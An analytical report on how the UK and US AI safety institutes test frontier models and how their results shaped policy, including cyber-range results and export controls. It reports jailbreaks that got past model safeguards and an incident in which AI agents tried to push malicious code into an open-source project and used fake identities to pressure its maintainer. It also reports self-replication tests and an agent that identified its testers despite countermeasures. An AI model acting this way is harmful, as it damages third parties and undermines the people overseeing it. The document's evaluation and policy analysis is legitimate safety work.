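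Other governments also noticed the Mythos results. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted Kendall saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She wanted Britain to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and planned to use a July meeting of AI security institutes to publish advice on evaluating models. Kendall was promoting her own department's work, but Irving also wrote that the results had received "wide pick-up" in the British government and abroad.

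The April numbers were out of date by mid-May, when Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

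The institute again listed what its evidence could not show: how the rate of progress would change, when models would reach particular levels of ability, and how they would do against "defended enterprise systems" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

### A score that depends on the computing budget

A model works through a problem by producing tokens, short pieces of text that each take a little computing power, so testers limit how many it can produce. On the cyber ranges, Mythos could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results were still improving at that limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

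The institute found in March 2026 that this affects one of the most popular ways of describing a model's ability. AISI defines a model's "horizon" as the difficulty, measured by how long a task would take a human, at which its success rate falls below 50 per cent. A model that is good at two-hour tasks but usually fails at longer ones has a horizon of about two hours. But it may fail at the longer tasks only because the testers stopped it too early. When the researchers raised the limit, the horizons got longer.

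AISI then ran tests with large computing budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare as well as cybersecurity, and reported the results in a July briefing. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that there were seven sets of tests, and that extra computing raised success rates by up to 25 per cent. The gains were especially large in cybersecurity and software. Longer tasks needed more tokens, and newer models made better use of a large budget than older ones.

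Suppose a minister hears that a model can complete 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If the testers used a small budget, the minister should read this as an estimate for attackers who spend no more than the testers did. A criminal gang might spend ten times as much and do better, and a foreign intelligence agency might spend a thousand times as much. The minister needs to know how much each attempt cost, and whether the model was still improving when the testers stopped it.

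If the model had stopped improving long before the limit, the low score is fairly reassuring, because more computing alone would probably not have helped. If it was still improving at the limit, the score is only a minimum. Some low scores would stay low with any amount of computing, because there are tasks a model cannot do.

Comparisons between models can also mislead. If newer models gain more from a large budget, a test with a small budget will make them look too similar to older ones, and a minister will think that AI is improving more slowly than it is. If testers give a new model a larger budget than they gave the old one, some of the apparent progress will come from the extra budget. The simplest protection is to compare models at the same budget, preferably at several budget levels.

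This leaves officials to decide how much to spend on testing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The cost comes partly from long attempts and partly from repeating many tasks several times. The institute benefits if ministers believe that good tests are expensive, but its evidence is convincing, and the result for Mythos fits it.

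If a test is so easy that a model passes almost everything, a larger budget does not help researchers tell how much further the model could go. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the existing tests of their hacking ability, and that without new tests policymakers would have no clear way to predict what the models could do. By then the institute was building harder ranges with the NCSC.

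### The letter to Andy Burnham

The institute's most prominent advice to a minister was the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026, rather than a test result.

Burnham read two passages to the parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published by Byrne, the MP who had asked about AI. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They added that "how far this goes is highly uncertain", including whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement). In the second, they concluded that AI could outpace human control.

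A minister can respond to the Mythos result by telling companies to update their software. It is much harder to know what to do about a forecast that its authors call highly uncertain.

Burnham kept that uncertainty when he read the letter aloud, which was better than Kendall and Jarvis did in April. After the first passage, he said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript these are Burnham's own words, but the Straits Times attributed them to the letter. If the transcript marks the quotation correctly, the newspaper reported a politician's comment as the institute's finding within a few hours.

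Downing Street's announcement was also stronger than the passages he read. Burnham said in it that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and its summary opened with a warning about systems that "could build themselves without human control". Neither statement contradicts the directors, who thought this was possible, but someone who read only the announcement would not learn how unsure they were.

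It is not clear who drafted the letter. Neither director is a scientist, so researchers presumably supplied or checked the technical claims. The timing suggests that Burnham already knew roughly what it would say. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned his recent conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. He also told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter may have been written partly to put on the public record what the institute had already told him in private.

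At the same time, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also gave the institute the further task of publishing details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami.

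The letter probably did not cause all of this. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he told the committee that people in AI companies had also asked governments to intervene. He was already moving towards this position, and the letter gave him an official scientific source for it.

Burnham also had evidence from real attacks. He told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he suspected that the attackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, apparently in response to that attack and not to the letter.

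These reports fill a gap in the institute's evidence, because a test can show what a model can do but not whether criminals are using it. However, some of the increase could come from victims being more willing to report attacks or quicker to blame AI. The attackers also did not need new methods, since none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, according to the NCSC (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

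### The December result

The day after Burnham spoke to the committee, the institute published its most alarming cyber result so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos attacked in April. The designers had not planted a way in, but two OpenAI models got in without human help.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main numbers:

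| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the network. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote on X.

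This result is much less ambiguous than April's. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate on this network is at least about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The computing budget also matters less to the minister's conclusion, because almost any criminal could afford $168.

The test still had limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not simply have repeated the attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Researchers therefore could not say whether the models would have avoided detection in a real company.

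The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its advice was stronger than in April: organisations should take whatever they could off the internet and fix security flaws in the remaining systems within hours instead of days. It warned that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

But the NCSC also kept the caveats. It wrote that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. This explained the result better than the ministers' letter in April did, probably because the NCSC had reviewed the design of the test and its officials already knew what a success would and would not prove.

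The NCSC also used the institute's research to estimate how long defenders have. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are less capable than the best private ones, but their users can remove the safeguards. In July AISI found that the best open model was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match the December result during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could match it between January and April.

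Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and the institute published the results on 1 December. De Zoete and Burnikell therefore almost certainly knew about them when they wrote to Burnham on 29 November. Ministers probably knew too, although nobody has confirmed it.

No minister appears to have commented publicly on the result by 5 December. The government had already promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December, and ministers may have been waiting for that. In April, they had written to the country's business leaders within two days of a much weaker result.

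## How have test results shaped decisions in Washington?

The US centre's tests had their clearest effect in June 2026, after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. The centre's staff helped judge whether the company's fixes were good enough to bring the models back. The centre also tests Chinese models and publishes the results, but it is hard to find a decision that followed from them.

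### Who receives the results?

The centre cannot block a model or order a company to fix one, so its results matter only if they reach somebody who can act on them.

| Who receives them | Route | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary | Through the director of NIST | Impose or lift export controls |
| White House | Through the science adviser and the national cyber director, who help to manage the centre | Set policy and coordinate agencies |
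| Security agencies | Through the TRAINS taskforce and joint testing | Prepare defences and run secret tests |
| Federal buyers | Through an agreement with the General Services Administration | Choose which models to use |
| Developers | Through voluntary testing agreements | Fix faults or delay a release |
| The public | Through published assessments | Decide whether to trust a model |

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the federal government. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the centre about USAi, a secure platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI models. According to GSA, the centre supplies tools and advice on method, and GSA evaluates the models itself. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the tests should cover security and performance in the work federal staff do,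 and that agencies will get guidelines for testing a model both before and after they start using it.

This makes sense for a small centre, which could never test every model for every office. A model's score on a hacking test is also a poor guide to how well it summarises benefit claims. But neither announcement gives the centre a veto, so a buyer can ignore its advice.

In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after contract talks over military use of its models broke down, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*. It was the Pentagon's best-known decision about an AI supplier that year, and testing seems to have played no part in it.

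### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity |
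| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, phones the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about a flaw in the safeguards |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

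Export controls limit what foreigners can obtain, and Lutnick used them to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and the export order became in effect a domestic recall. It was the first known case, according to The Record, of a government using export controls to pull AI software rather than chips or other hardware. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Lutnick that night about having to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, Axios reported.

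### What evidence did the government have?

The decision began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its business partners. They had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, which led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a route to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the report showed nothing special. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

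Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. More than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess the report, concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work. The government has published no evidence to the contrary, so the public case for the order is weak, although the government may have had better evidence that it could not publish.

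A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the order. Any tests before the order must have been quick, because Jassy phoned on Thursday and the letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Lutnick gave no details of the concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had by then received only verbal evidence.

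Officials were annoyed with Anthropic for other reasons too. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that they had threatened the company with export controls around the end of May, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened. After Amazon's warning, officials thought Anthropic was dismissing the problem, while the company's side denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. If these complaints influenced Lutnick, the decision was partly about whether the government trusted the company, and no test of the model could have settled that.

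### Had the centre tested the models first?

The centre's staff tested Fable's safeguards after the order, and probably before the launch too. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had worked for weeks before the release with "the US government", the UK institute and several private organisations to attack the safeguards. It did not name the centre in that statement. On 30 June it wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards, but did not give dates. The centre has had an agreement to test Anthropic's models since 2024, so it would be surprising if it had not taken part before the launch.

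Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's launch. If so, somebody in the administration had accepted that the safeguards were imperfect. Anthropic had warned at the launch that no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around its safeguards, and the UK institute had reportedly found ways past some of them. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway, but by that standard the government had also known.

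Lutnick and Bessent may never have seen the results of the earlier tests, or they may have seen them and given more weight to a phone call from Jassy, the head of Amazon. Either would be a failure of advice, because the tests had already addressed Jassy's question of how much harm a partial failure of the safeguards could do.

### The talks that followed

The centre's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit with Trump, Axios reported. Commerce officials planned to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff on Monday 15 June. The NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined the technical talks. Anthropic also had a meeting scheduled with the CIA.

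At first Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the US official, the centre and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The heads of the agencies then approved the changes one by one.

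Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account if the praise covers the version that the government had just forced offline. The researchers may have thought the original safeguards were very good but still had one fault that needed fixing. The centre does not seem to have published its own view, and the endorsement The Record reported appears to come from Anthropic.

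Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No law required developers to get his approval for a new model, but after June they might reasonably have acted as if one did. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

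### Testing Chinese models

The centre can test most leading Chinese models without anyone's permission because they are open-weight. Its staff download the models and run them on rented servers, so they do not have to send their test questions to a Chinese company.

| Model | Published | Overall ability | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | The best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks |
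| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | 32 per cent on a set of hard challenges, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Similar to a US model released four months earlier |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | – | The most capable open-weight model |

To estimate how far behind a model is, the centre uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. It assumes the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. The centre then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

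CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

A single score for overall ability hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics, scoring 97 per cent on one test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. But at rewriting software in another programming language, it scored only 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. The centre gives five subjects equal weight, and would have found a smaller gap if it had given mathematics more weight.

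According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is only about two months behind. The centre's estimate is more believable than the company's because some of its tests are not public, so a developer cannot prepare a model for them, and because it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results.

The reports on Z.ai's models were more worrying. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build working exploits in ten practical tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. The hacking result fits UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier.

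Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they could also cite the centre's assessment from 12 days earlier.

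### How officials used the findings

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to argue for American AI, saying in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests partly supported this. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. But the centre had tested only one Chinese company's models, which is not enough to show that all foreign AI is dangerous.

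The later results gave American officials less to boast about. In 2025 the centre had found that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best. In May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. The centre published the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 results without a triumphant quotation from Lutnick and recommended no action in either report. Neither report seems to have led publicly to a federal restriction or purchase.

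The findings could weaken the case for the June order. The cybersecurity experts who opposed it argued that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind", so taking Fable away from defenders would give attackers time to catch up. The centre had published much the same estimate six weeks earlier.

### Why so many Chinese models?

In 2024, the centre published joint tests of American models with the UK institute. Since it was renamed in June 2025, all the assessments of named models in NIST's list of the centre's news have been of Chinese models.

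The centre's published reports reveal much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. The political explanation is that Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. The 2025 tests also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims, a fault that would be expected mostly in Chinese models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations, but the centre still published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July.

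There are also good technical reasons to test Chinese models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it once people have removed its safeguards. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so a centre worried about hackers would have tested them without being told to. Publishing results on an American company's models might put the centre's access to unreleased models at risk, but publishing results on Chinese models does not. The reports also include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of building exploits, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

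The centre probably published mainly about China for political reasons, and its technical staff decided which models to test and how. There is little sign that politics changed the results, since the centre reported that V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The UK institute, which had no instructions from Trump, also chose to work with the centre on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Political bias would be easier to rule out if the centre also published a full assessment of an American model.

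### Before or after the decision

The Kimi K3 test is a good example of testing early enough to be useful. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Neither government could stop the release, but companies with weak defences had a few days' warning. Nobody had yet taken a position that the testers had to support.

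In June the centre's staff had the narrower job of judging whether Anthropic had done enough for Lutnick to lift an order he had issued at the president's direction. When they said "not yet", Anthropic changed its product. That is more power than voluntary testing usually gives. But the staff would have found it much harder to say that the order had been unnecessary.

An earlier test could have shown whether other models already on the market could do the same thing. Anthropic reported on the night of the order that they could, so a first answer need not have taken weeks. If the centre had confirmed this, Lutnick would have known that removing Fable would do little to stop attackers. He might still have acted, since a government cannot always wait for a full evaluation when it believes a dangerous tool is in circulation. But he could have chosen a shorter or narrower restriction.

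Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with engineers and computing power to help the testers. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, and how easy it is to use and find. The comparison with existing tools seems to have been missing in June. But companies should not be the only ones to score faults in their own products, and the centre would be an obvious choice to check their scores.

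OpenAI's experience shows why developers would want such a scale. In late June it was holding daily technical talks with the government about GPT-5.6, which at least came before a general release. But OpenAI had no insight into the government's talks with Anthropic, Axios reported, and there was no agreed standard that its model had to meet.

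## What do the institutes publish, and what do they keep back?

The UK institute publishes research papers, software and evaluations of named models, but keeps back its most dangerous test questions and an unknown number of results. For its first two years it shared results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US centre also publishes evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, and writes guidance on testing, which it first releases in draft for public comment. Neither body seems to have published its agreements with developers, which would show what a developer can ask it to leave out.

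### What researchers, officials and developers expect

Machine learning researchers usually publish their methods, data and results so that others can repeat the experiment and find mistakes. Publishing also helps them get their next job, which matters to people on two-year appointments. Officials, by contrast, keep a document inside the department unless they have a good reason to release it, and leaking a secret one can be a crime. Developers share unreleased models on the understanding that the testers will not tell competitors what the models can do or when they will launch.

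Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a new model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Another researcher would need the prompt to check the finding. A security official would want to keep the prompt and the answer secret, and the developer would want time to fix the fault before it became public.

In the software industry, someone who finds a security flaw customarily tells the company privately, then publishes the details once the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. AI is harder because a company can often repair faulty code completely, but a new safeguard may stop one version of a prompt and let through a slightly different one. Testers who wait for a complete fix before publishing could end up never publishing.

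### Who can delay or change a report?

Developers normally see findings before the public does. In the first joint UK and US test, in autumn 2024, the institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the company released its model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They did not say whether Anthropic also saw a draft of the report or could change it.

The public descriptions of the institutes' agreements with companies mostly cover what each side will share. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, listed agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, but did not explain who has final approval of a report. The agreement with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, and a co-author can ask for changes. For the institute's own evaluations, a company can probably correct factual errors and ask the testers to remove trade secrets. Outsiders cannot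 tell whether any agreement also lets a company delay an embarrassing result, which would be more worrying.

The UK institute is part of the Cabinet Office, so a minister could probably stop it from publishing something, though no case is publicly known. Officials in Washington reportedly stopped the centre from publishing something in June 2026. Security agencies in both countries can keep back anything that draws on their secrets. Members of the public can request documents under freedom of information laws, but the exemptions for national security and commercial secrets probably cover most of what an outsider would want to see.

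The US centre is also trying to reduce how much confidential material changes hands. In March 2026 it agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets people analyse data without receiving a copy of it. NIST wants evaluations that are scientifically rigorous and meet developers' security requirements. If this works, testers will have fewer secrets to protect, so developers will have fewer reasons to ask for cuts. It would not help when the finding itself is dangerous or embarrassing.

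### Six kinds of publication

The UK institute's output since 2024 falls into roughly six types.

| Type | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A study of how chatbots persuade people, in the journal *Science* | December 2025 |
| Evaluation of a named model | A test of whether GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks nobody asked for | September 2026 |
| Survey of many models | The *Frontier AI Trends Report* | December 2025 |
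| Guidance | Technical practices for companies developing frontier AI | October 2026 |
| Software | Inspect, a framework for running tests | May 2024 |
| Incident report | An account of AI agents' misbehaviour during a cyber test | August 2026 |

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra reported that, in simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. AISI published this on 28 September, so it was willing to criticise OpenAI's flagship model even while its own early access to American models was in doubt. But it compared the model with OpenAI's older ones and not with rivals', so the finding gave no competitor an obvious advantage.

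The incident report was embarrassing for the institute as well as for the developers. During a routine test, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the institute made the incident public about a week after the test. In October the institute published an account of the security changes it had made and an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Few outsiders would otherwise have known about the incident, so an official worried about the institute's reputation could have argued for saying nothing.

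### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute published its first public survey of what it had learned from testing more than 30 models over two years. The survey was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

The testers repeated most tasks ten times with each model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives these results, among others:

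- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024.
- The success rate on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.
- One model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, for certain malicious requests, as another released six months apart from it.

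The survey shows trends well but is little use for comparing products. The institute wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and it mostly combined results from many models. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which of those two models was 40 times harder to jailbreak, though a minister deciding whether safeguards are improving may not need to.

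The institutes publish some results long after the tests. AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and private models, which named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also cited internal tests from 2025. Naming models has not become steadily more common. The institutes named Anthropic's model in their 2024 joint report, but according to AISI, the models in an international exercise led by Singapore the next summer were called A, B, C and D. The names mattered less there because the exercise was meant to improve methods of testing agents in nine languages.

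### How Inspect works

Inspect, the institute's most widely used product, is a free software framework that lets a researcher write a test once and run it on many models. UK AISI's *Inspect* explains the framework's three main parts with a simple test of whether a model can track what people in a story know.

1. The dataset contains questions and correct answers. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry".
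2. The solver gets an answer from the model. In this example it tells the model to reason step by step, collects the answer, and then has the model criticise its own work.
3. The scorer compares the result with the correct answer. Models often reply in long sentences, so the example uses a model to judge whether the reply contains the right fact.

A hacking test has the same parts. The dataset describes a target and records the text hidden there. The solver is an agent that lets the model type commands on an isolated computer, shows it the results, and repeats this until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. The scorer checks whether the model found the text.

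Separating the parts makes experiments easier to control. A researcher can give the agent better tools without changing the questions, or switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's by editing a few words in a command. Inspect also logs each attempt, so someone who doubts a score can read what the model did. A person can take the model's place, giving researchers a human score for comparison.

### Why a government gave it away

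By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code. METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. The AI Security Institute reported that Apollo Research, a British firm that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other countries' institutes use Inspect.

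The institute could give Inspect away because the framework contains no dangerous knowledge. The secret material is in the datasets, so a team can publish the software that runs a biology test and keep the questions on a secure computer.

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wanted governments, researchers and companies to share a technical foundation for testing models. If two institutes use the same framework, one can rerun the other's test without rebuilding it, and they can find out more quickly why their results differ. The institute also gets free improvements from outside engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think British testing firms would benefit too if Inspect became the industry standard, because they could recruit people already trained on it and work with the teams improving it.

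The same familiarity should help the institute hire. A researcher who has used Inspect at METR or Apollo could start useful work at the institute almost at once, and a candidate can read the code before applying and judge how good the engineers are. Engineers who work on secret tests also get something public to show a future employer. Nobody has published figures on how many recruits came to the institute this way.

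Inspect can increase trust in the institute's methods more than in its individual results. A developer who thinks a test was unfair can check how the framework runs an agent, but an outsider cannot check a score without the dataset and the logs. When institutes share a tool, a fault in a standard scorer could also give several of them the same wrong answer.

The institute no longer maintains all of this alone. Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, now develops the framework with the institute, according to UK AISI and Meridian Labs' *Inspect*. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains *Inspect Evals*, the companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. It now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report faults and send logs. This makes the collection less open, but checking strangers' code takes skilled people a lot of time.

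### The engineering playbook

In June 2026 the institute published a guide to the systems around Inspect. The AI Security Institute's playbook has five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Tests that researchers can repeat and compare across companies |
| Isolate | Containment that is stricter for riskier work |
| Connect | A record of researchers' use of companies' models, and control over the cost |
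| Run | The computers, data and tools a researcher works with every day |
| Scale | Supercomputers for running the largest open-weight models |

A small country setting up its own institute could copy the whole design, and a university could copy just one layer. The playbook may be more useful to them than another set of test results, because results go out of date when the next model comes out, while every new team has to work out how to run untrusted code safely.

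Publishing detailed descriptions of a testing platform carries some risk, because a model that has read them might find it easier to recognise a test and behave better than usual. In April 2026 AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute can reduce the risk by keeping its exact settings private. Publishing the design also makes outsiders more likely to find its weaknesses.

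### American drafts and public comment

The US centre follows NIST's usual process for guidance. Staff publish a draft and invite anyone to comment by a fixed date. They then revise it, sometimes issue a second draft, and publish a final version that companies can follow if they wish. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on one such draft until 31 March 2026.

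The current draft concerns uplift, the difference an AI model makes to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) The 90-day comment period is fairly generous, since NIST (2026) allowed 39 days for another draft that month, on attacks against AI systems.

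Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they give AI to a randomly chosen group of participants and not to the rest. In a biology trial run by the UK institute, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. UK AISI gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9 for the odds ratio, presumably the 95 per cent confidence interval, so the trial found a clear effect but didn't measure its size precisely.

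*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems in such studies. Even choosing a comparison group is difficult, now that ordinary search engines include AI answers. Writing good instructions is also different from carrying them out in a laboratory, and the model participants used may be outdated by the time a long trial ends.

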